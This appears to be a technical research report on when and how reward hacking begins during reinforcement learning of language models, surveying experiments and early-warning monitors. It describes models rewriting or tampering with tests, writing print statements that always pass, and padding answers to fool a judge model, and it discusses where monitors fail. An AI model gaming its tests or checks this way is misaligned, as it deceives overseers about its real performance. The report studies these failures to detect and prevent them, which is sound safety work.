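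In every run except the one that rewarded a set format, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. In that run, it took about 140 steps just to rise from 20% to 30%. The researchers suggest this was because the format was hard for the model to produce. When they asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

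They instead link the date of onset to how often the feature already appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and it took off last. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the feature most closely associated with good answers took off third rather than first.

The largest collection of onsets is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 runs. The runs used 33 recipes, each specifying the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. In most runs, the prompt named a checking function without showing it, and the model could get full reward by writing its own version. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled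 answers are hacks.

Runs that differed only in their random seed could reach onset at very different times. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5% over eight recipes, and an error of 44.5% for one recipe. A higher hack rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Sampling more answers per problem made onset earlier, presumably because rare hacks turned up sooner.

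Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that contains no language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every step, it draws answers from these probabilities and uses their rewards to shift the log-odds, both for the same problem and for others. The researchers fitted the strength of these effects to ten real runs of the smaller model. On eight new recipes for the larger model, the simulated median onset was off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of the median of five real runs. The simulator can be more accurate because its median comes from 100 simulated runs, while a median of five is noisy.

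Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. This would happen if no run reached 50% and every run received the final step as its onset. Without that recipe, the errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%.

In a harder test, the researchers used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Predicting the onset in this environment evidently does not require measuring the loss landscape. The landscape may still have changed, because the fitted influences could summarize however the parameters were changing.

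Attempts at reward hacking can fade and then return during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) allowed two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to rewrite the tests for their own code. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own solutions failed the new checks. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that could not fail, and did so for most of the remaining training. Both models showed this pattern with all five seeds.

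The models seem to return to hacking when they earn too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama did return to it. Tighter limits on how many correct answers could contribute to each update also made both models return to hacking sooner.

Some models reliably discover a loophole. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time before training, and hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. Researchers design environments like this one to produce hacking, so the results may give a misleading impression of how easily it starts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. It reports that reinforcement learning produced hacking less readily than expected, possibly because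 Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another.

Where hacking takes hold, the hack rate usually stays low for dozens or hundreds of steps and then climbs over tens of steps. The remaining question is whether such a climb needs a special explanation.

### A sharp curve from one simple rule

The one-parameter policy from earlier in the report can serve as a null model, meaning the simplest account that a more elaborate one has to beat. It picks the exploit with probability p, and its parameter θ is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). If time is measured in units of one over the learning rate times the exploit's reward advantage, plain policy gradient gives

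dθ/dt = p(1 − p).

Integrating this gives the time needed to climb from p to 50%:

T(p) = 1/p − 1/(1 − p) − 2 log(p/(1 − p)).

Going from p = 0.1% to 50% takes about 1,013 units, and the rise from 10% to 50% takes only the last 13. On a graph of the whole run, the hack rate would look flat for almost 99% of the run and then rise sharply. Yet expected reward increases steadily with θ, so there is no second minimum, no barrier and no change of mechanism.

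Other update rules give gentler curves. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour instead of its parameters. In this model it produces logistic growth, in which the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Many of the experiments above, including CHERRL and SimHack, used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With only two possible rewards, the rule becomes dθ/dt = √(p(1 − p)), which falls between the other two.

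| Update rule | Time from 0.1% to 50% | Part spent between 10% and 50% | Time to 50% from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1,013 | 13.3 | 10,017 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 63 | 5.3 | 200 |
| Natural gradient | 6.9 | 2.2 | 9.2 |

The units differ between rows, so only the shapes are comparable. In the middle row, the exploit's reward advantage cancels out because a larger advantage also raises the standard deviation. This may help explain why CHERRL's shortcuts spread at nearly the same speed after the onset whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar speeds to how hard each feature is to produce. The cancellation would be only partial in their runs, because the ordinary score also varies.

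The model is an illustration, since a real network shares its parameters across thousands of prompts and one run can contain many exploits. Still, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides data to compare with the model. In its experiments, Llama-3.2-1B earned a hidden extra reward for using a particular word. In one set, Llama wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers repeated the training with six different words.

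"Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and reached 50% after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps, or 1.6 times as long. The natural gradient predicts a factor of 1.7, the rule with the standard deviation predicts 2.5, and plain policy gradient predicts 4.3. "Ocean" started at 0.47% and took 44 steps, or 2.4 times as long as "midnight". For that comparison, the three rules predict 1.3, 1.9 and 3.1, respectively. No single rule fits both comparisons.

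Chance accounts for some of the extra delay with rare words. Each step used 128 answers, and more than half of such batches would not contain a word with a frequency of 0.47%. The starting frequencies are also rough, since the three lowest, 0.16%, 0.31% and 0.47%, are what one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories would give. Even the rarest word, "Tuesday", had reached 47.7% by step 100, which supports Prime Intellect's conclusion that rare hacks take longer to emerge but are not safe.

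In a related set of runs, the rewarded word went from almost never appearing to appearing about 50% of the time in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeoff, but that peak doesn't by itself indicate a phase transition. The variance of a yes-or-no reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of receiving the reward, so it is largest at 50% whatever causes the rise.

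Adding a third choice can make the wait longer. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.9, a failed answer 0 and the exploit 1, and that the model currently picks them 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the time. Under plain policy gradient, the exploit at first becomes rarer, by about 6% per unit of time, even though it earns the most. This happens because training is mainly replacing failed answers with honest ones, which raises the honest option's parameter about 400 times faster than the exploit's. Under a natural gradient, the exploit would grow from the start.

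Mei and Osband (2026) call this effect self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* and note that escape can be exponentially slow. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), plain policy gradient spent about 8 million updates near an inferior choice. The method eventually converges to the best choice, so even a plateau that long doesn't imply a local minimum. The starting point can matter a great deal. In a small example in *Ray Interference* (2019), half of the runs that began with low performance hit a plateau where learning was about ten times slower than necessary.

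This competition between options fits the experiments in which honest reward was scarce. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the visible task while keeping the hidden word the same. The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the task was nearly impossible, 47 when it was trivially easy, and 77 when it was moderately hard and the model could keep improving. Both extremes leave little honest progress for the updates to reinforce. Wu and Tang's experiments limiting correct answers are also consistent with it.

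### How the choice of measure shapes the curve

The choice of threshold affects the reported onset much more under some growth laws than others. In the null model with plain policy gradient, a run that starts at 0.1% passes 2% at time 956 and 50% at time 1,013, so either threshold gives nearly the same onset. Under the natural gradient, the two times are 3.0 and 6.9, so the higher threshold more than doubles the reported onset. CHERRL's ranges show the same contrast in real runs, where the choice of threshold hardly changes the onset for self-praise but moves it by almost half for the set format.

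The result also depends on which answers a researcher counts. CHERRL measures the shortcut only among top-scoring answers, where hacks are naturally more common. Suppose that 5% of all answers are hacks, and that 40% of hacks but only 5% of honest answers reach the top group. Hacks then make up just under 30% of that group, enough to pass three of CHERRL's four thresholds for how common the shortcut must be.

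*Steering RL Training* uses a relative test that counts a run as having hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers. A model that solves 20% of its problems meets the test with a hack rate just above 20%, while one that solves 45% needs more than 45%. With the same underlying hack rate, the stronger model would appear to start hacking later.

The two papers that study the self-written checking function also label answers differently. If an answer solves the problem but includes a rigged test, Deng and colleagues call it a hack, while *Steering RL Training* does not. The distinction between attempts and successes matters even more in Wu and Tang's runs, where hacking begins at the first step if we count attempts and at about step 25 if we count successes.

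Smoothing spreads a sudden jump over several steps. CHERRL averages each signal over five steps, from two before to two after. If a hack rate went from 0 to 100% in one step, the smoothed curve would rise through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 100%, and it would pass a 15% threshold two steps before the jump. This doesn't matter in an analysis after the fact, but a live monitor could not use future steps.

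Averaging over seeds can have a much larger effect. Imagine 40 runs that each jump from 0 to 100% in a single step, one at each step from 81 to 120. Their average rises in a straight line over 40 steps, although no single run rises gradually. Their median does jump, at the middle of the range, but it hides how much the onsets differ. Since onsets in SimHack vary so much between seeds, researchers should plot individual runs or align them at their onsets before averaging.

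Finally, small samples make the early part of the curve look flatter than it is. SimHack's standard setting produces 256 answers per step, so at a hack rate of 0.1%, about 77% of steps would contain no hacks. The rate could rise tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and still look like zero on the graph, which would make the later, visible rise seem abrupt.

### Amplification or a switch between solutions?

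If hacking begins by amplification, training makes an existing behaviour more common in small, continuous steps. A switch between solutions, as described in singular learning theory, would instead move the network from one region of low regret to another. Either process can produce the same steep rise in hacking, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

One source of evidence is the exploit's probability, p, before the exploit becomes visible. In the null model, the speed at which the log-odds change depends only on p. Researchers could plot that speed against p for several runs. If the points from all runs fall on one curve, amplification explains the onset well. If the log-odds suddenly start changing faster while p is still tiny, something else has changed. Perhaps the model has learned a skill that makes the exploit work.

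Such a plot needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities. EleutherAI has tried to get them with importance sampling, which draws exploits from a distribution where they are common and then corrects for the difference. Early in training, its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. If that error shrank during training, it would create a false rise in the log-odds, whereas a constant error would only shift them.

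Changing the starting probability provides a stronger test. Researchers could train several copies of a model on different small numbers of example hacks, then run identical reinforcement learning on each. Making the exploit ten times rarer, from 0.1% to 0.01%, should delay the onset by a factor of about 10 under plain policy gradient, 3 with division by the standard deviation, and 1.3 under a natural gradient. The experiment suggested earlier varies only the exploit's λ, and a shift in onset there would favour the free energy account. The honest task would have to be equally hard in every run, because SimHack shows that the starting hack rate alone does not determine when hacking begins.

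Restarting a run from one checkpoint with many random seeds would show how much the timing of reward hacking depends on chance. If the onset depends on the model happening to find a rare exploit, onset times should vary widely when the restart comes before the first rewarded hacks and much less when it comes after them.

The change of strategy that Wu and Tang report is the best candidate for a switch in these experiments, because the successful hacks differ in kind from the early ones. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like from their attempts at honest solving. Alternatively, a few rewrites with print statements may have been present from the start, and training may have reinforced them once the failing kind had died out. Sampling tens of thousands of answers from the first few checkpoints would help to decide between these explanations. If the later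 strategy already appears there at a low rate, reinforcement could explain the change without a new strategy emerging.

Reversing the reward would test directly for a barrier. Researchers could pause a run when the hack rate is 50% and change the reward so that the exploit earns slightly less than honest work. In the null model, the policy immediately reverses and retraces its path. A network that had crossed into a separate basin could keep hacking until the penalty became large enough to remove the barrier. The pause has to come halfway because a policy that already hacks 99.9% of the time would seem stuck with or without a barrier. It hardly ever tries honest work, so plain policy gradient would need 1,013 units of time to bring it back to 50%.

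## Has the landscape been measured while a model learns to exploit its reward?

Researchers have only partly measured the landscape while a model learns to exploit its reward. As of early December 2026, no known study estimates the LLC, or a related quantity from singular learning theory, at checkpoints before, during and after the onset of reward hacking. Researchers have tracked the LLC through reinforcement learning with a correct reward, and other geometric quantities while models learned to hack their rewards.

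### The learning coefficient under a correct reward

Elliott and colleagues come closest in method. Their gridworld has only 14,520 states, so they could compute the regret exactly and identify each stage from the agent's policy, without using the LLC. They trained 25 agents that differed only in their random seed, and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each stage. The average estimate was 28 while the agents moved up or left at random, 126 while they headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese only if it lay on the way, and 329 once they went straight to the cheese.

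The standard deviations in the last two stages were 47 and 85, so an estimate of 170 would be plausible in either. A monitor would have to look for a rise within one run, because no fixed value separates the stages.

The LLC rose when the agents stopped heading for the corner, a shortcut that works in some mazes. This is direct evidence for the theoretical case in which a simpler shortcut scores worse than the intended solution and is learned first. But the reward was correct, and the agents were giving up a shortcut, whereas a model that starts hacking its reward is adopting one.

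The timing of the stages is less informative. A reward adds less to the agent's return the later it arrives, and a higher discount rate makes this loss smaller. Long detours then cost less, so the agent gains less by giving up its random movement. Agents with higher discount rates took longer to reach the corner-seeking stage, or skipped it. The free energy formula and simple amplification both predict such a delay.

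### Sharpness when a model fools its judge

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit at sharp maxima of the proxy reward, where a small change makes the reward fall steeply. If two similar answers have nearly the same true reward but very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about the difference. A policy at a flat maximum rarely produces such pairs, because small changes to its answers hardly affect the proxy reward.

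The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, while language models choose discrete tokens. It shows that a sharp peak implies an error in the proxy, but a proxy can also overrate a whole region of similar answers without any sharp peak.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the true reward. At each checkpoint they shifted the parameters in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in proxy reward as the sharpness. They also recorded the gradient norm, the steepness of the landscape at the current point. A penalty kept the policy close to a reference model, which they periodically reset to the current policy. After each reset the gradient norm jumped while the reward climbed, then fell once the reward had settled. Sharpness and the proxy's error on the policy's own answers fell with it.

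The three quantities therefore moved together, but in a run that produced a better policy rather than one that exploits its reward. The sharpness measure is also closer to an average curvature, because 32 random shifts in a model with a billion parameters will hardly ever line up with a single steep direction. Random error inflates the measure too. If the landscape were flat and each of the 32 measured falls had independent error, the largest would still be about two standard errors above zero.

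A second experiment did include the onset of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved school mathematics problems, and a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters scored its answers from 1 to 5. Although the judge was given the correct answer, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed, and the gradient norm increased as the hacking began.

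This is the most direct observation of local geometry at an onset, but simple amplification also predicts it. In the earlier one-parameter policy, the gradient is about 25 times larger at a hack rate of 50% than at 1%, and it has no sharp maximum. The gradient shrinks again once the exploit takes over, so a gradient norm that stayed high would need another explanation.

Ackermann and colleagues also added a penalty on the gradient norm to the training objective. Without any penalty, the test accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

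That result suggests that the hacks were sharp, but a gradient penalty can also stop an exploit that isn't. Take the one-parameter policy again, with hack rate p and reward advantage Δ, write g for its gradient Δp(1 − p), and subtract (c/2)g² from the objective. The parameter θ then changes at the rate

dθ/dt = g × [1 − cΔp(1 − p)(1 − 2p)].

With Δ = 0.4 and c = 50, the bracketed term reaches zero at p ≈ 6%. A hack rate that starts below this would stall, even though the landscape is one smooth slope up to a plateau.

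An honest skill that started equally rare and earned the same advantage would stall too. In the experiments with the judge, however, the smaller policy's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 41.0% with the gradient penalty and to only 20.7% without it. The penalty evidently held back hacks more than honest answers, which favours the sharpness explanation. Measuring the sharpness of an honest and a hacked solution with equal care would test this explanation directly.

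The exploit outscored honest answers, so it belongs to one of the two theoretical cases in which the proxy reward rises at the switch. λ also rises in only one of them, and we can't tell which case this is from the gradient norm or sharpness. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy has flat but wrong maxima, their penalty could even cause hacking, and the gradient norm could mislead a monitor.

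In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against a reward model and tracked sharpness, measured as the drop in reward after a small, unfavourable change to the generated images. Sharpness had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores of two other preference models, but two quantities that both drift during training can correlate strongly without any closer connection. This sharpness also describes how the reward varies with the image, not with the generator's parameters, so it concerns the reward model's landscape.

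### A turn in the direction of learning

Reinforcement learning seems to change a language model along a fairly predictable path. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al., 2026) extrapolated the final parameter update from a short early window of training and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hacking begins when training leaves this path.

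They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the initial weights from the current ones and used singular value decomposition to find the output direction that accounts for the largest part of the change. They then computed the cosine between the directions at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the average cosine was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in nearly all types of weight matrix. In the hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower (about 53 degrees), and the cosine in the least consistent layers was sometimes below 0.1.

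The clean run is a useful control, but the measurement cannot establish when exploitation began. The proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so most of the switch happened between the two checkpoints. More checkpoints would help only partly, because each direction is calculated from the total change since step 0. If training moved one unit in one direction and then 0.2 units at a right angle to it, the cosine between the old and new totals would still be 0.98. The path could also turn because the model was learning a second honest skill.

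To test whether the direction matters, the researchers briefly trained the model on clean worked solutions and treated the main directions of the resulting change as trusted. During reinforcement learning, they removed all other directions from the gradient. They compared this method with gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization, both of which favour flat regions. The scores below are true rewards, measured with the loophole removed.

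| Training method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The two methods that favour flat regions only delayed the collapse. The penalties may have been too weak. Or an exploit that uses a hint in the prompt may work across many problems and wordings, and so form the kind of flat but wrong maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warn about. It could then be an example of the theoretical case in which an exploit scores better without being more complex. Estimating λ at the honest and hacked checkpoints could test that.

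The trusted directions also depend on clean solutions, which contain information about the intended task that the proxy lacks. The result comes from a preliminary workshop paper on one model and one kind of loophole.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients differently, to sort individual answers. It computes how the parameters would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely, and groups answers by the direction of that change. The method compares answers at one checkpoint and does not measure the shape of the regret landscape around that checkpoint.

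### How the measures can disagree

Sharpness, gradient norm, update direction and λ describe different features of a landscape. For example, a model with two parameters, x and y, might start training at (0, 0). The intended solution is at (1, 0), and near it the regret exceeds its local minimum by (x − 1)² + y². The exploit is at (2, 0), and near it the excess is 100(x − 2)², so y has no effect. λ and sharpness depend only on the excess, so the exploit can have lower overall regret than the intended solution without changing either measure.

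| Measure | Intended solution | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Largest rise in regret within a distance of 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gradient norm at the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated λ, weak localization (nβ/γ = 1,000) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Estimated λ, strong localization (nβ/γ = 0.001) | 0.002 | 0.083 |

Switching to this exploit makes the landscape 100 times sharper and halves λ, because the exploit is steep in one direction and completely flat in the other. Sharpness also depends on the units. If we measure distance from the exploit with z = 10(x − 2), the excess regret becomes z², which is no sharper than at the intended solution, but λ is still 1/2.

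The gradient norm is zero at both minima. In real training, noise keeps the parameters slightly off the minimum. At a distance of 0.01 along x, the gradient is 0.02 near the intended solution and 2 near the exploit, so the gradient norm partly reflects sharpness near a minimum. On a long, even slope, however, the gradient norm can be large while the curvature is zero.

The total update points in the same direction for both solutions because both lie along the x-axis from the starting point. If the exploit were at (1, 1) with the same shape, the cosine would drop to 0.71 and nothing in the table would change.

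The last two rows use the formula for quadratic losses from Ji and colleagues. With weak localization, the estimate measures the number of steep directions and correctly falls by half. With strong localization, it is roughly proportional to the total curvature and rises about fortyfold while the true λ falls. A reported rise in the LLC at the onset of hacking could therefore reflect a rise in sharpness rather than in λ.

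### Singular learning theory applied to the judge

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the largest application of singular learning theory to a reward problem, studies a reward model instead of a policy. The model has 9 billion parameters, was built from Gemma 2, and had learned from human preferences to favour long and heavily formatted answers.

They sampled parameters near the trained checkpoint with SGLD, as for an LLC estimate, but used the samples to calculate susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how a benchmark loss, averaged over the posterior, would change if one training example had slightly more weight. It equals minus the covariance between the benchmark loss and the example's loss relative to the average training loss. If the two rise and fall together across the samples, giving the example more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers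 calculated susceptibilities for the training pairs, reweighted the data accordingly and retrained the reward model.

Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the better answer had the plainer style, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style favoured the better answer, and went from 70.6% to 69.1% where the styles matched. So the new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. The weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 without being recalculated.

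Retraining had the intended effect, which shows that samples of the local posterior can carry useful information in a large model. But the samples came from a finished reward model, and the experiment did not follow a policy as it learned to exploit one. Susceptibilities also do not show that favouring length and formatting has a lower λ than judging quality. Elliott and colleagues suggest extending the method to reinforcement learning by varying the reward function, which would measure how the posterior around a policy responds to a small change in its reward.

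### Emergent misalignment and its phase transitions

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The fine-tuning is supervised, so the model learns to imitate example answers and has no reward to exploit. A transition here would be only an analogy for the onset of reward hacking.

Physicists describe phases with order parameters, a few quantities that characterise each phase, and finding good ones takes intuition. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) instead looks for abrupt changes in the whole distribution of a model's outputs as the prompt or sampling temperature changes, or as training proceeds. This method can find transitions that nobody thought to look for, but it measures behaviour, which can also change abruptly through simple amplification.

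*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares misalignment with the loss on the narrow training data. In most cases misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. A graph of misalignment against training steps could therefore show a jump where a graph against loss shows a smooth trend.

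The study also varied the learning schedule to see whether training would reach different solutions. It found no meaningfully different ones, and apparent differences between runs shrank as the evaluation samples grew. The runs may have reached the same local minimum, or different minima with the same problem. These results describe loss and behaviour, so they don't support or rule out any of the theoretical cases about λ.

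### A system small enough for exact measurement

The policy in one recent experiment is small enough that λ would be much easier to estimate. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each. They calculated the probability of every answer at every step, so their hack rates contain no sampling error. An LLC estimate could likewise use the exact regret.

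For each problem, the checker gives a reward of 1 to the correct answer and to one wrong answer. This is the theoretical case in which honest work and the exploit earn the same reward and only λ distinguishes them. The researchers varied how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer. If all of them do, a network could earn full reward by always giving that answer, which is plausibly simpler than multiplying.

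Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the total probability the model assigned to accepted answers. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, the average was 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. These results are for a learning rate of 0.001, the smallest of three that earned almost the same reward in the shared case. At a learning rate of 0.003, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The learning rate does not appear in the free energy formula, so the difference in λ cannot be the whole explanation.

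Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlapping gradients. Because the problems share parameters, making a wrong answer more likely on one problem usually makes it more likely on others. Training on problems that accept the answer raises its probability, while training on problems that reject it lowers it. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

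In a simplified version of the analysis, training amplifies a wrong answer when the accepting problems' share of the influence exceeds the policy's current success rate, and suppresses it when the share is lower. The success rate rises during training, so training can amplify a wrong answer early and suppress it later without a change of basin. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a related effect in an artificial task. Changing the geometry of the rejected answers changed whether and when hacking emerged, even with the same initial acceptance rate and share of hacks.

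Estimating λ throughout the multiplication runs would distinguish these explanations better than another hack-rate curve. If the fixed answer is the simpler solution, λ should fall as that answer's share grows at the higher learning rate, while the reward stays nearly level. If λ does not fall, the overlap between gradients would better explain the hacking.

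## Which signals have given warning before hacking was visible?

Researchers have tested several warning signs of reward hacking that do not involve measuring the loss landscape. Each has to improve on simply sampling outputs and checking them for hacks. If a model hacks 1% of the time, checking 300 outputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one hack, provided that the checker can recognise it. A signal that appears only after the hack rate has passed 1% is therefore useful only if it takes less work than sampling or reveals hacks that the checker would have missed.

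### Asking the model about known hacks

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed. These tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any value, stop the test process early, or tamper with the tests' configuration file. A complete set of tests served as the true reward.

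At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and candidate solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether a specific mechanism would let it pass that test without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers call the ability to answer these questions well PRIME. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which the model's answers to all three questions score at least 4.

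Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. The model's answers about correctness passed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, those about the test at step 47, and those about the mechanism at step 103. The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

That lead depends on both thresholds. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold "descriptive" and report that nearby values give the same order of events, but they did not fix a threshold in advance and test it on new runs. A 25% hack rate is also a late definition of onset, because plain sampling would have found hacks well before then.

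A better test is whether the score predicts later hacking among checkpoints with similar current hack rates. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by score and current hack rate, then recorded each checkpoint's hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
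| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The score clearly adds information to these broad groups. It may add less to a precise measurement of the hack rate, because the top row includes rates as different as 0.1% and 4%.

The simple amplification model from earlier in the report shows how much this could matter. Beigi and colleagues trained with GRPO, so the version that divides by the standard deviation applies. The speed comes from a later experiment, in which their model's hack rate rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps. At that speed, a hack rate of 1% would grow to about 3% after 20 steps, while a rate of 4% would grow to about 33%. The hack rate would also pass 1% about 44 steps before it reached 25%, so plain sampling could have given as much warning as the PRIME score. This calculation is rough, but it shows why the comparison needs hack rates measured to a fraction of a percent.

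### What happens when the reward changes

The 22-step rise comes from an experiment in which the researchers copied the model at step 180, when it hacked about 40% of the time, and continued training with different rewards. Under the true reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

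Beigi and colleagues think the unchanged score probably explains why hacking returned so quickly, but the remaining 3% hack rate could also explain it. In the amplification model, a policy that starts at 0.09% takes about 7.5 times as long to reach 25% as one that starts at 3%, which matches the observed ratio. Their result still shows that a low hack rate after correcting the reward is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

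The high score under the true reward is a bigger problem for a monitor, because an alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding while the model was hardly hacking. In a comparison of models, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. The questions measure whether a model can explain a hack when asked, and a capable model may be able to do that before training begins. All the switches to other rewards started at step 180, after the score had risen. A run with complete tests from the start would show how much of the early rise comes from ordinary learning.

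When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. This is better evidence of a specific precursor than the overall score is, although the model had already learned to hack by then.

The researchers also looked for the same abilities in the model's internal activations, where the signals appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than in the answers. But they found the directions for these abilities using a checkpoint from step 200, so nobody could have used them to warn of hacking at step 164 in that run. Directions from an earlier run might work, but that would need a separate test. Removing the directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected ordinary coding accuracy, which suggests the model uses them when it hacks.

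PRIME needs both examples of the hacks it is meant to predict and complete tests to confirm that they are hacks. A developer who has both could often close the loophole. PRIME would be more useful if questions about known exploits also gave warning of unknown ones, but these experiments do not test whether they do.

### Estimating exploits that are too rare to sample

EleutherAI tried to measure the exploit rate while it was still too low for ordinary sampling to detect. Its method, reasoning interpolation, starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model, called the donor, on exploits without reasoning. The donor's reasoning about a problem then tends to lead towards an exploit but still resembles the original model's. The researchers give the original model the opening words of that reasoning and let it finish.

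These openings make exploits more common, so the estimate has to correct for how much less likely the original model is to produce them. Suppose the donor is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce a certain opening, and the original model exploits the problem 10% of the time when it continues from there. The corrected exploit rate for that opening is 0.1/1,000, or 0.01%. The importance sampling estimate is the average of these corrected rates over many openings sampled from the donor.

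The researchers tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, during supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of exploits, with no reward. They compared the estimates with rates from direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
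| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 600 to 100,000. The donor rarely produced the openings that most often led to exploits, so the average missed them. A few samples with very large weights can instead make an estimated probability too high, even above 100%. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the real rate rose.

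Despite these errors, the trend for each type of exploit was informative. EleutherAI predicted which types would eventually exceed a 10% exploit rate, using only the slope of the estimates at the first few checkpoints. Six of the 16 cases exceeded that rate. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that exceeded the threshold ranks above a randomly chosen case that did not, was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 with checkpoints up to about step 14. The second figure was 0.52, close to chance, when an unrelated language model wrote the openings.

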